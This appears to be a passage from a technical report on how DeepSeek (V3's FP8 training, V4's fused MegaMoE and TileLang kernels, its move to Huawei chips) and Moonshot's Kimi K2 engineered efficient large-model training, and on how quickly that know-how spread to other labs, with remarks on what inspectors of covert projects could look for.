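- the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the last, which turns numbers into predictions
- the routers that choose experts
- the normalisation steps
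- attention

DeepSeek kept the master copy of the parameters and the accumulated gradients in 32 bits, but reduced the optimiser's two running averages to BF16, which saves four bytes per parameter. Narrower exceptions included the results of attention, which it stored in a custom 12-bit format because the backward pass uses them in two calculations, one of them sensitive to rounding.

The tiles complicated the backward pass. A multiplication needs its groups to lie along the dimension it sums over, which for the weight gradient is the tokens, so the numbers in 1 × 128 tiles must be converted again into 128 × 1 tiles. Square blocks would avoid this because they keep their shape when the matrix is turned on its side. But when DeepSeek tried them for the multiplication that passes gradients back from layer to layer, a model with 16 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens, diverged.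 The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* hypothesizes that this happened because gradients differ greatly in size from token to token, so a block covering 128 tokens often contains an outlier. An engineer could not have predicted from the arithmetic alone that square blocks, which work for weights, would fail for these gradients.

### The missing bits in the tensor cores

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. The multiplications can be done in 8 bits as long as the running total has many more bits. Programmers generally expected 32-bit totals, but DeepSeek found that the H800's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, kept only about 14 bits.

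The hardware takes 32 products at a time, aligns them with the largest, and cuts off everything beyond 13 bits after the largest one's leading bit. A running total of 1,024 can then change only in steps of 1/8, so the circuit discards any further products of 0.1, however many there are. In a preliminary test with two random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek measured a maximum relative error of nearly 2%. Larger models make the problem worse because their sums are longer.

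DeepSeek fixed this by stopping the tensor cores before the total grew large. After every 128 products, the kernel copies the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary cores, which add it to a true 32-bit total. A sum of 4,096 products becomes 32 short sums. DeepSeek found that 128 was the smallest interval that improved accuracy significantly without slowing the computation much. The copying interrupts the multiplication, but two groups of threads normally share the tensor cores, so one can multiply while the other moves its sums.

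The same interruption made the small tiles affordable. With one scale per tensor, a kernel can add up all the products and apply the scale once at the end. With tiles, every stretch of 128 products has its own scales, which the kernel must apply before adding the stretches together:

result = Σ over groups (activation scale × weight scale × sum of the group's 128 products)

Hopper's tensor cores could not apply such scales. The kernel was already sending the partial sums to the ordinary cores every 128 products, so it could multiply them by their scales there with little extra computation.

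Nvidia's documentation gave only a vague warning. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), the instruction manual puts the precision of these FP8 sums on Hopper chips above half precision and below single precision, or somewhere between 11 and 24 bits. Finding the actual figure takes a fairly simple experiment. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), Khattak and Mikaitis, two numerical analysts at the University of Leeds, measured it on a range of Nvidia GPUs. They had the chip add 1 and two equal tiny products, and raised the tiny products until the sum changed. On the H100, they found the same 13 bits. They also found that an older matrix instruction on the H100 accepts FP8 numbers but silently converts them to 16 bits and uses the more precise 16-bit circuits, so a programmer who tested that instruction would have seen no problem.

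DeepSeek did not invent the remedy either, and it credits CUTLASS, Nvidia's public library of matrix kernels, with the idea of moving sums to the ordinary cores.

### The tests against BF16

DeepSeek checked the recipe by training two models in both FP8 and BF16 and comparing the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The smaller model had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The larger had about 230 billion and trained on around 0.9 trillion. For both, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers well within the normal randomness of training.

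V3 has almost three times as many parameters as the larger test model and trained on about 16 times as many tokens. DeepSeek had no BF16 version of V3 to compare it with, and making one would have cost more than the original run. The full run had no irrecoverable jumps in the loss, and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. This is good evidence that the recipe is stable at full size, but it doesn't rule out that 8-bit training made the model slightly worse.

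Other teams have found this kind of extrapolation unreliable. Nvidia's staff report in *Nemotron-H* (2025) that their FP8 results on small models "did not generalize" and that they needed at least 8 billion parameters for a useful check. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that larger models tend to diverge later in FP8 training. Tang, Kang and colleagues give the clearest demonstration in *Delta-Matching* (2026), where they ran attention in FP8 as well. At 569 million parameters, the loss was only modestly worse than in BF16. At 1.67 billion and 5.29 billion, the models first tracked their BF16 counterparts and then deteriorated, the larger one sooner. DeepSeek avoided this fault in V3 by keeping attention in higher precision, and its test models were far bigger. But a rounding error that builds up slowly could still have gone unnoticed in a test of 0.9 trillion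 tokens.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *Nemotron-H* describes FP8 models that had slightly worse loss than BF16 models but matched or beat them on benchmarks. DeepSeek's appendix compares only the loss curves.

### How much faster training becomes

DeepSeek did not publish a comparison of training times with and without FP8. Others have since measured gains well short of the doubling that the chip's specifications suggest. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, reports a utilisation gain of roughly 15% from FP8 with DeepSeek's tile and block sizes.

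In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, break down where the rest goes. They timed a small mixture-of-experts model on four of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs. Matrix multiplications and expert traffic took up 65% of kernel time under BF16, and 8-bit formats cut the time they took by a quarter to a half. Converting numbers to and from 8 bits added back a tenth of the original kernel time. Overall throughput rose by 21%. For small matrices, conversion can take more time than it saves. A 1,024 × 1,024 multiplication ran at about a third of its BF16 speed. Mixture-of-experts models are prone to this because they divide their tokens among many experts, which makes each expert's matrices smaller.

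Training in 8 bits also saves less memory than one would expect from the number of bits. Tao and colleagues keep two 8-bit copies of each weight, one for each direction in which the training step uses it. With their scales, these take slightly more space than one BF16 copy. Memory use fell only because the activations and communication buffers shrank.

### Numerical analysis, hardware probing or model research

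Choosing the tiles, the number format and the length of the partial sums is numerical analysis, a long-established field that studies how rounding errors build up. Finding the 14-bit limit meant probing the hardware. Writing a kernel that moves partial sums without leaving the tensor cores idle is an infrastructure engineer's job. Deciding which parts of a model can tolerate 8 bits is closer to a research scientist's, because the only way to find out is to train models and watch them.

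More than one occupation at DeepSeek contributed to the work. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to "deep collaboration between our infrastructure and algorithm teams" and to extensive experimentation. The company had to weigh model accuracy against hardware speed when it tried a logarithmic number format for sending activations between GPUs. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, training with the 8-bit version was more accurate than with either FP8 format. But Hopper chips calculate logarithms too slowly, and converting the numbers during the transfer would have added 50% to 100% overhead to communication, so DeepSeek dropped the format.

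Most of the ideas in the successful recipe were public. The remedy was in CUTLASS, and a 2023 industry standard defined "microscaling" formats, in which small blocks of numbers share a scale. DeepSeek notes that these formats resemble its tiles. Coarser methods could also work. Nvidia trained a 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model in FP8 with a single scale per tensor by leaving the first and last four layers in BF16.

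Chips for testing were probably scarcer than ideas. The larger test model resembled DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. If it had about as many, each training run on 0.9 trillion tokens took around 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Testing the effect of rounding required two such runs, which together used about 7% as much computation as V3's pre-training. A brilliant numerical analyst without a cluster could have proposed the recipe but could not have shown that it was safe for a run costing millions of dollars.

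### From custom kernel to library setting

DeepSeek released its FP8 matrix kernels as a library, DeepGEMM, and others took up the recipe within months. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (August 2025) states that Nvidia used "DeepSeek's FP8 training recipe" for an entire run of 20 trillion tokens, more than V3's 14.8 trillion. Nvidia made only cautious changes, such as keeping a few layers in BF16 and the optimiser's averages in 32 bits, and saw no instabilities. By March 2026, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, which documents Nvidia's training library, listed the same tiles and blocks as the recommended FP8 setting for Hopper chips.

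Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, made much of the kernel work unnecessary. Its tensor cores support MXFP8, a microscaling format in which every 32 numbers share a scale that is a power of two. The hardware applies the scales during the multiplication, so software no longer has to interrupt it. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, keeps 25 bits in ordinary FP8 sums, up from 13. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, knew of no published measurement for the block-scaled instruction that MXFP8 uses. Nvidia's Transformer Engine, a standard library for low-precision training, runs DeepSeek's recipe on Blackwell only by imitating it with MXFP8. DeepSeek had asked chip makers for these improvements, but its request did not cause them, because Nvidia had already announced Blackwell's support for microscaling when V3 came out.

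Blackwell also supports 4-bit formats, including Nvidia's NVFP4, which uses even smaller blocks and finer scales. In the peak speeds collected by Tao and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, the speedup from using fewer bits grows with each generation. The figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, are preliminary.

| GPU | BF16, trillion FLOP per second | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | not supported |
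| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | up to 17,500 | up to 35,000 |

The new formats also had pitfalls, one of which Nvidia found early. In MXFP8, software must round each block's scale to a power of two, and the microscaling standard suggested rounding down. If the largest number in a block is 500, rounding down gives a scale of 1, and the 500 is cut to 448. Rounding up gives a scale of 2 and cuts nothing. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025) showed that rounding down degraded training and rounding up fixed the problem. With rounding up, the perplexity of an 8-billion-parameter model, a measure derived from the loss, stayed within 0.5% of BF16's over 15 trillion tokens. Nvidia ran the test on Hopper GPUs that imitated the new format, so it measured accuracy but not speed.

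Tao and colleagues later confirmed the effect on a model with 167 billion parameters. They split one run into three branches and trained each on about 11 billion more tokens. The branch that rounded up ended within 0.0005 of the BF16 loss. The branch that rounded down was 0.022 worse, and its gradients were 51% larger. By then Nvidia had built the rounding rule into its libraries, so a newcomer hardly needed to know about the problem.

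Four-bit training is following the same path, but faster. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (September 2025) reports a 12-billion-parameter model whose loss closely tracked that of an FP8 version over 10 trillion tokens. *Dory1.0-4B* (November 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens with Transformer Engine's NVFP4 recipe, about 20% faster than in BF16. By then, DeepSeek had begun using 4-bit numbers in its V4 model. There is less evidence for the largest runs, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) leaves open whether its findings on medium-sized models apply to them.

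### How long the know-how stayed rare

Nvidia was using DeepSeek's recipe in a full-scale run within eight months of its publication, and the recipe was a recommended library setting after about fifteen. Nvidia was better placed than anyone to copy it, so eight months is probably close to the minimum. If DeepSeek had kept the recipe secret, other labs would have taken longer to catch up, but they would still have done so, since a university team could measure the 14-bit limit and the new chips were coming anyway. A reasonable estimate is that a competent team without specialists had to wait a year to a year and a half for this technique.

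Low-precision training can still fail even with ready-made recipes. Zhang applied MXFP8 to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which one program generates answers and another learns from them, and met seven failures, five of which produced no error message. In one case, 8-bit numbers in the output layer turned the model's predictions into invalid values, but the program finished normally. In another test, MXFP8 made training 5% slower. FP8 attention is harder, and when Tang and colleagues tested it, even the kernels in Nvidia's own library produced a clearly worse model, with a loss of 1.61 against 1.42 for BF16. The researchers' correction brought the loss back to 1.42. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon University, so people outside the AI companies can also solve new problems of this kind.

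A list of everyone who could run stable FP8 training in December 2024 would have been short. By 2026 it would have been nearly useless to an inspector, because a covert project could select the same method in a software library. People who can diagnose the next unexplained loss of accuracy are harder to replace, but an inspector would have to look for them among numerical analysts, kernel engineers and research scientists.

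## DeepSeek-V4: fused kernels and a language that replaces hand-written GPU code

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, both able to read a million tokens at once. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. The company estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the best closed models.

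At six operations per active parameter per token, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, three times as much as V3. V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter less than V3. Even so, before post-training it beat V3.2, an update of V3, on most benchmarks. Xu and colleagues credit this result to architecture, data and training methods. They don't report GPU-hours for either model, so outsiders cannot calculate V4's utilisation as they could for V3. They do describe the engineering, much of which had changed since V3.

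### A whole expert layer in one kernel

DualPipe hid V3's expert traffic by sending it while another batch was being computed. For V4, DeepSeek's engineers hid it within a single layer and a single batch. The work of the experts in a layer has four stages: dispatch, two rounds of matrix multiplication, and combine. If each stage is a separate kernel, an expert that has received all its tokens can't start computing until the other experts have received theirs. An earlier system, Comet, overlapped dispatch with the first multiplication and combine with the second, but treated the two pairs separately.

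V4's kernel divides the experts into small groups, called waves, and starts calculating for a wave as soon as that wave's tokens are there. With four waves, the work proceeds like this:

| Period | Tokens arriving | Experts calculating | Results returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wave 1 | – | – |
| 2 | wave 2 | wave 1 | – |
| 3 | wave 3 | wave 2 | wave 1 |
| 4 | wave 4 | wave 3 | wave 2 |
| 5 | – | wave 4 | wave 3 |
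| 6 | – | – | wave 4 |

Suppose a wave's tokens take 1 unit of time to arrive, its calculations take 3, and its results take 2 to return because they have twice as many bytes as the tokens. Four waves take 24 units if no stages overlap. With the overlap, the GPU waits 1 unit for the first tokens, calculates for 12, and waits 2 for the last results to leave. The total is 15 units, so the layer runs 1.6 times as fast.

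DeepSeek wrote the kernel in CUDA and released it as MegaMoE, part of its matrix library DeepGEMM. One of its less obvious design choices is to have the receiving GPU read the tokens from the sender's memory. If the sender pushed them in small pieces, it would have to notify the receiver about each piece, and those notifications are slow on current hardware.

### How much bandwidth is enough

Waves can hide the traffic completely only if it takes no longer than the calculations. Xu and colleagues derive the condition from the work that one expert does on one token. In V4-Pro, a token is a list of h = 7,168 numbers, and each expert has three matrices of size h × d, where d = 3,072 is the expert's internal width. Every entry in a matrix costs one multiplication and one addition, so the three matrices cost 6hd operations. As in V3, each number takes one byte on the way to the expert and two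 on the way back, so the traffic is 3h bytes. If C is the chip's arithmetic rate and B the bandwidth of its link, the traffic stays hidden when

3h / B ≤ 6hd / C, which simplifies to C / B ≤ 2d = 6,144 FLOP per byte

One gigabyte per second of bandwidth is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. At this ratio, V4-Pro has the following requirements on the chips discussed earlier.

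| Arithmetic rate to cover | Trillion FLOP per second | Bandwidth needed per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| H800, average during V3's pre-training | 340 | 55 GB/s |
| H800, FP8 peak | 1,979 | 322 GB/s |
| B200, FP8 peak | 4,500 | 732 GB/s |
| Rubin, FP8 peak (preliminary) | 17,500 | 2,848 GB/s |

Neither link in V3's cluster, InfiniBand at 50 GB/s or NVLink at 200 GB/s, could have kept up with an H800 running at full speed. The formula slightly overstates the bandwidth needed, because it assumes that every chosen expert is on another GPU and that the chip reaches its peak speed.

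The length of the token's list, h, and the number of experts per token both cancel out. This leaves only d, the expert width, which the model's designers choose. V4-Flash has experts 2,048 wide, which lowers the threshold to 4,096, so it needs 50% more bandwidth for the same arithmetic rate. A research scientist who makes the experts narrower can therefore undo an engineer's overlap without changing the code.

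DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for this balance, because more bandwidth than that adds little. It also complains that a kernel keeping arithmetic, memory and network busy at once draws so much power that the chip slows itself down. Another complaint is that SwiGLU, the function applied between the two multiplications, requires exponentials and divisions that delay the matrix circuits. DeepSeek proposes replacing it with a function that needs less computation, which would change the model to suit the kernel. It did the opposite when it dropped V3's rule that a token could go to at most four machines. To keep V4's training efficient without that rule, it redesigned how it divides the model among GPUs.

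### What the speed-ups cover

In general inference, meaning ordinary use of a finished model, MegaMoE's method ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as what Xu and colleagues call strong non-fused baselines. It ran up to 1.96 times as fast where delay matters most, such as in serving agents at high speed and in reinforcement-learning rollouts, the step in which the model generates its answers. Rollouts often end with a few long answers still running, so batches are small and more of the time is spent waiting.

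None of these figures is for pre-training, where V4 still used an adjusted version of DualPipe. They also don't measure how much waves add to a system that already overlaps some of the work, as Comet does. The gain in rollouts lowers the cost of post-training. That stage took only 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours, but V4's was more elaborate. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and merged their abilities into one, so post-training probably took a larger share of V4's GPU-hours, though DeepSeek doesn't give the figure.

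LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* reports that the developers of SGLang, a free program for serving models, had the MegaMoE kernel running on Blackwell chips the day V4 was released, with DeepSeek's cooperation. Other chip makers took months to rebuild the kernel for their own hardware, and their versions are more limited. AMD's *Mega MoE* documents a version for training that works only in BF16 and does not support the adjustable router bonuses DeepSeek uses to balance its experts. *Mega MoE* from Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU company, covers a single machine with up to eight GPUs.

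### What TileLang leaves to the programmer

MegaMoE is an exception in V4, because DeepSeek wrote most of the other kernels in TileLang, a language embedded in Python. *TileLang*, by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), most of them at Peking University, starts from the observation that AI kernels follow simple patterns. A kernel moves a block of data, called a tile, into fast memory, calculates with it and moves the result out. Making these steps run fast is difficult.

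Their main example multiplies two matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers. The programmer cuts the result into 64 tiles of 128 × 128 and assigns each to a block of threads. The program states that pieces of the two inputs go into shared memory, a small fast store on the chip, and that the running total stays in registers, which are faster still. A loop then repeats three steps 32 times: copy a piece of the first matrix, copy a piece of the second, multiply them and add the product to the total. A last line copies the finished tile out. The compiler does the rest:

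- It divides the tile among the threads. With 128 threads, each one holds 128 of the 16,384 running totals.
- It arranges the data in shared memory so that threads do not get in each other's way when they read it.
- It chooses the instructions that drive the tensor cores.
- It overlaps the copying of the next pieces with the multiplication of the current ones, and inserts the necessary waits.

In CUDA, the programmer has to handle these problems. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reports in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包* (2026) that senior engineers commonly spent weeks polishing such a kernel, and that TileLang cuts the code for a matrix multiplication from more than 500 lines to about 30.

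Easier languages already existed. The best known, OpenAI's Triton, hides threads and memory from the programmer altogether. Wang and colleagues object that this limits experts, who sometimes need to place data by hand or insert their own PTX. TileLang lets experts override the compiler's choices one at a time.

DeepSeek adopted TileLang because V4's complicated architecture would have become hundreds of small operations in a standard library, each a separate kernel. Fused TileLang kernels replaced the vast majority of these, and the language also let researchers try out new kinds of attention quickly. DeepSeek trusted TileLang more by then than in 2025, when it released the experimental model V3.2-Exp and recommended its TileLang kernels for readability and research but its CUDA kernels for high performance. By September 2026, according to a company statement quoted by Long Yue (龙玥) in *对标英伟达CUDA！*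 (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, most of the operators used in training V4 were implemented in TileLang.

The kernels listed in CodeKK's *TileKernels*, which copies the description of DeepSeek's public TileLang library, mainly choose experts, convert numbers between formats and mix signals between layers. The heavy matrix multiplications ran on DeepGEMM, so TileLang could account for most operators without accounting for most of the computing time.

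### DeepSeek's work on the compiler

DeepSeek's engineers also improved TileLang. Each time a program calls a kernel, the CPU first checks that the data has the right type and shape. In Python these checks took tens or hundreds of microseconds, which can be longer than a small kernel takes to run. The engineers made the compiler generate the checking code together with the kernel, which cut the time to less than one microsecond.

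They also connected the compiler to Z3, a program that proves or refutes logical statements. A compiler may rearrange code only if it can prove that the result stays correct, for example that an index never runs past the end of an array. Z3 lets it prove this more often and so apply more optimisations, though compilation takes a few seconds longer.

In a third change, DeepSeek aligned TileLang's rules for arithmetic with those of Nvidia's compiler, so that a TileLang kernel can match a hand-written CUDA kernel bit for bit. Someone still has to write the CUDA kernel for that comparison. The rules matter because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

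### Kernels that give the same result every time

DeepSeek wanted this exactness throughout V4. Its kernels are deterministic, so repeating a training step gives identical numbers. This makes it much easier to tell whether a jump in the loss comes from a faulty chip, a programming error or the model. The kernels are also batch-invariant, meaning that a token's result does not depend on which other tokens are processed with it. Without this, a model can behave slightly differently when it generates answers in reinforcement learning than when it learns from them.

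The difficulty is that many fast kernels split a long sum among several parts of the GPU and add the pieces in whatever order they arrive. DeepSeek stopped using this method in most matrix multiplications and recovered the lost speed in other ways. For attention, it wrote one kernel that handles a whole text on a single streaming multiprocessor and another that spreads a text over several and is designed to add numbers in the same order as the first. In the backward pass, each multiprocessor collects its gradients in a separate buffer, and a final step adds the buffers in a fixed order.

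Xu and colleagues report minimal overhead. The LMSYS team, which built its own system for reinforcement learning with V4, used standard settings to make some operations run in a fixed order and lost about 10% to 15% of throughput. The two systems are too different for an exact comparison, but the figure roughly indicates how much throughput the custom kernels save.

Unlike V3's training, V4's suffered repeated jumps in the loss. One of the two remedies was to choose each token's experts with a slightly older version of the model's parameters. This made training about 20% slower, so the engineers built a system that detects a jump, returns to a slightly earlier point in training and switches the remedy on for a limited time. DeepSeek admits that it does not really understand why either remedy works.

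### Four-bit experts and an optimiser that needs whole matrices

V4's use of FP4 is more limited than the 4-bit pre-training Nvidia has tested. DeepSeek introduced it in post-training, for the experts' weights and for part of the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. The method, quantization-aware training, adapts the model to low-precision numbers before release. In every training step, the software rounds the 32-bit master copy of each weight to FP4, converts the result to FP8 and calculates with that. It then uses the gradient to update the master copy as if no rounding had happened.

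Converting V4's weights from FP4 to FP8 loses no information. FP8 has enough digits to hold any FP4 number exactly, so the only risk is that a value falls outside FP8's range. Each group of 32 FP4 weights has its own scale, but a 128 × 128 block of FP8 weights shares one, so FP8's extra exponent bits have to cover the differences between the groups' scales. They can do so as long as the largest scale in a block is no more than about 16,000 times the smallest. DeepSeek checked that V4's weights stay within this limit, so it could reuse its FP8 training software unchanged.

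The benefit so far is less memory and less data to move. Current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8, though DeepSeek calculates that future ones could be a third more efficient.

DeepSeek chose the new optimiser, Muon, because models learn faster and more stably with it, but it made more work for the engineers. V3's optimiser adjusted each parameter separately, so engineers could cut the parameters into equal shares for the GPUs at any point. Muon needs the gradient of a whole matrix at once, so DeepSeek's software assigns complete matrices to GPUs and balances the load with a knapsack algorithm, a standard method for packing items of different sizes. Outside the experts, each GPU manages at most five matrices, and the leftover space adds less than 10% to memory use. The engineers also halved the traffic for the experts' gradients by sending them in BF16. Adding them in BF16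 along the way would have let rounding errors accumulate, so the GPUs first exchange the pieces and then add them in 32 bits.

### The move to Huawei's chips

Xu and colleagues say they validated the wave method on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek at first released only the CUDA version. On 30 September 2026 it published Ascend versions of TileLang and five libraries. Long quotes DeepSeek's claim that every TileLang operator used in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart, and that performance came close to the hardware's limit in several key tests.

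The code's portability depends on the language it is written in. The TileLang library got a second backend, so the same Python calls now run on either company's chips. DeepSeek opened separate Ascend repositories for DeepGEMM and the communication library DeepEP. A hand-written Ascend example, PTO ISA's *PTO MegaMoE Dispatch + Combine Fusion Example*, has its own files for sorting tokens, fetching them from other chips and multiplying. DeepSeek also had help that few others could get. It thanks Huawei's engineers for their support, and *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which Huawei supplies chips and basic software while DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineering to run them.

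The chips work well for serving. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash, a later model, handles substantial traffic on Ascend 950 chips. Over two hours, requests averaged 98,000 tokens, most of them already cached, and answers came at about 138 tokens per second. But Leiphone wrote in September that DeepSeek still trained mainly on Nvidia hardware, and that a small mismatch in the communication software could ruin a training run without any error message. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely primarily on Huawei's software by 2028 or even 2027.

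### Less skill, or skill in a different place

Xu and colleagues' account supports the view that languages like TileLang make the skill less scarce. They describe the fused kernels as "delivering optimal performance with minimal effort". LMSYS, an outside team, had a similar experience. It adapted several TileLang kernels to V4 by launch day and rewrote one to run better on small batches. A programmer who understands the algorithm but has never arranged shared memory by hand can now write a decent kernel.

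DeepSeek's account also supports the case that the skill has moved. DeepSeek values TileLang for "supporting deep, iterative optimizations within the same codebase", which is expert work. It also had to extend the compiler with a theorem prover before TileLang met its needs. Wang and colleagues' one-line matrix multiplication calls code that specialists at Nvidia wrote, or hand-written code on AMD chips. Like V3's communication kernels, MegaMoE needed people who know the network, the tensor cores and the model's arithmetic well enough to schedule all three. Even the TileLang library was unfinished at first, and in the April version, preserved in the GitHub user Caerii's copy of *Tile Kernels*, DeepSeek warned that its kernels "do not represent best practices".

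Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different groups of programmers. Far more programmers can now write the ordinary kernels that a new architecture needs, and AI systems that write GPU code will add to the supply. The people who build compilers and fused communication kernels are still few. DeepSeek's TileLang library lists 16 authors. But once these experts finish their work, others copy it for free, so a project needs fewer experts than it benefits from.

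A covert project could download most of this, as with V3's 8-bit recipe, but it would need its own specialists if it used an unsupported chip or an architecture that the public kernels do not fit. An inspector looking for these specialists would have to include compiler engineers, who may work at a university or a chip company and may never have trained a large model. Job categories at the lab would help little, since DeepSeek lists V4's technical authors under a single heading, "Research & Engineering".

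## Kimi K2 and other small labs: different choices and borrowed code

DeepSeek's engineering could be excellent without being necessary for training a strong model cheaply. The closest thing to a test is Kimi K2, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2025. The model follows V3's general design, and Moonshot trained it on the same type of chip. But Moonshot used neither DualPipe nor FP8 arithmetic, even though DeepSeek had publicly described both seven months earlier.

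### A trillion parameters without DualPipe

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a training run on 15.5 trillion tokens. The run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, slightly less than V3's. Each H800 had a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, as in DeepSeek's cluster.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
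| Experts per layer in the router's pool | 256 | 384 |
| GPUs sharing one layer's experts | 64 | 16 |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 16, each with several slices of the model |
| Pipeline schedule | DualPipe | interleaved 1F1B |
| Format for most matrix multiplications | FP8 | BF16 |

Moonshot rejected DualPipe because it used too much memory. The schedule needs a second copy of the parameters and, according to Moonshot, of their gradients. K2 stored each parameter in two bytes and its gradient in four, for a total of about 6 terabytes. That is about 24 gigabytes on each of the 256 GPUs that hold one copy of the model, so a duplicate would have taken another 24 of each GPU's 80 gigabytes. At the same six bytes per parameter, V3 needed only about 4 gigabytes per GPU, because DeepSeek spread the model over 1,024 of them. Moonshot could also have spread K2 over more GPUs, but adding pipeline stages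 would have increased idle time, and using more GPUs per layer would have increased expert traffic. It judged this overhead prohibitive for a model of K2's size.

Moonshot instead chose an older schedule, interleaved 1F1B, and started more small batches during the warm-up so that each GPU could work on one batch while another batch's tokens were travelling to their experts. The interleaved schedule cuts the model into more slices, which adds transfers between pipeline stages. Moonshot hid all but the warm-up transfers behind the calculation of weight gradients, using the separation that Sea AI Lab had introduced.

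Moonshot's research decision to give K2 half as many attention heads as V3 made the overlap harder, because each layer has less calculation to run while the traffic is moving. The engineers responded by reducing the time the traffic takes. They spread each layer's experts across only 16 GPUs, so a token's experts sit on two machines at most, and K2 could drop V3's rule limiting each token to four machines. Each GPU also holds 24 of a layer's experts instead of four, so the load from popular and unpopular experts tends to even out. Moonshot found that this gave almost the best possible speed without further tuning.

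K2's training therefore had to overlap calculation with communication, but it could do so without DualPipe. Whether the simpler schedule used more GPU-hours than DualPipe would have is unknown, since Moonshot's account of the infrastructure gives neither the size of the cluster nor the length of the run. The simpler schedule did help Moonshot's researchers, because the same layout works on any multiple of 32 machines and they could run small and large experiments without redesigning it each time.

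### FP8 for storage, BF16 for arithmetic

Moonshot borrowed DeepSeek's number format, but only to save memory. It compressed some of the experts' activations to FP8 in DeepSeek's 128-number tiles and converted them back before using them. Small experiments showed no measurable increase in the loss. Moonshot avoided calculating in FP8 because a preliminary study had suggested that this might make the model worse.

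DeepSeek had tested the same question on larger models and made the opposite choice. Both choices look defensible. The developers of Ling-1T measured a gain of about 15% from FP8, and a lab expecting a similar gain could reasonably give it up to avoid a fault that might appear only after trillions of tokens.

The remaining activations still did not fit on the GPUs. Moonshot recomputed those that took little computation and moved the rest to ordinary memory, of which each machine had 2 terabytes. While a GPU works on one small batch, a separate copying circuit sends out the previous batch's activations and fetches those needed for the next backward pass. These transfers can slow network traffic because both use the same connection inside the machine, so the engineers had to check that the expert traffic still overlapped with computation. Moonshot had avoided DeepSeek's most exotic techniques,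 but it still needed people who could make calculation, network traffic and memory transfers run at the same time.

### What Moonshot gained from research

The saving Moonshot emphasises most comes from its optimiser. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon substantially outperformed the usual optimiser, AdamW, for the same amount of computation, but it made training unstable at larger scale. Attention gives every pair of tokens a score, and in a test model with 53 billion parameters the highest scores soon passed 1,000. Scores that high often make the loss jump or the run diverge.

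Moonshot's remedy, MuonClip, checks the highest score in each attention head after every update. If the score is above 100, the optimiser shrinks the weights that produced it. For a head with a maximum of 400, it roughly halves the weights on both sides of the multiplication, which brings the score back to 100. Heads within the limit are left unchanged. During K2's training, the highest scores stayed at the limit for about the first 30% of the run and then fell on their own. The loss had no spikes over the 15.5 trillion tokens.

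Moonshot also saved computation by using more experts. It trained small models that differed in the ratio of available to chosen experts. To reach the same loss, a model with V3's ratio of 32 needed 1.15 times as much computation as one with K2's ratio of 48, and a model with a ratio of 8 needed 1.69 times as much. Higher ratios kept reducing the computation needed, but Moonshot stopped at 48 because going further would have made the infrastructure more complex.

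K2 was a stronger model than the V3 of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, K2 solved 65.8% of the tasks and the March 2025 version of V3 solved 38.8%. Much of that gap probably comes from K2's later training on tool use, so it is weak evidence about the efficiency of pre-training. But Moonshot still built one of the best open models without using DualPipe or FP8 arithmetic.

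### From K2 to K3

Moonshot kept the K2 set-up for its next version, according to a passage from its report reproduced on the *Kimi K2.5* page of Glenn Lockwood's website. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, required much more new code. Moonshot wrote and published MoonEP, a library for expert traffic, and FlashKDA, a set of kernels for a new kind of attention.

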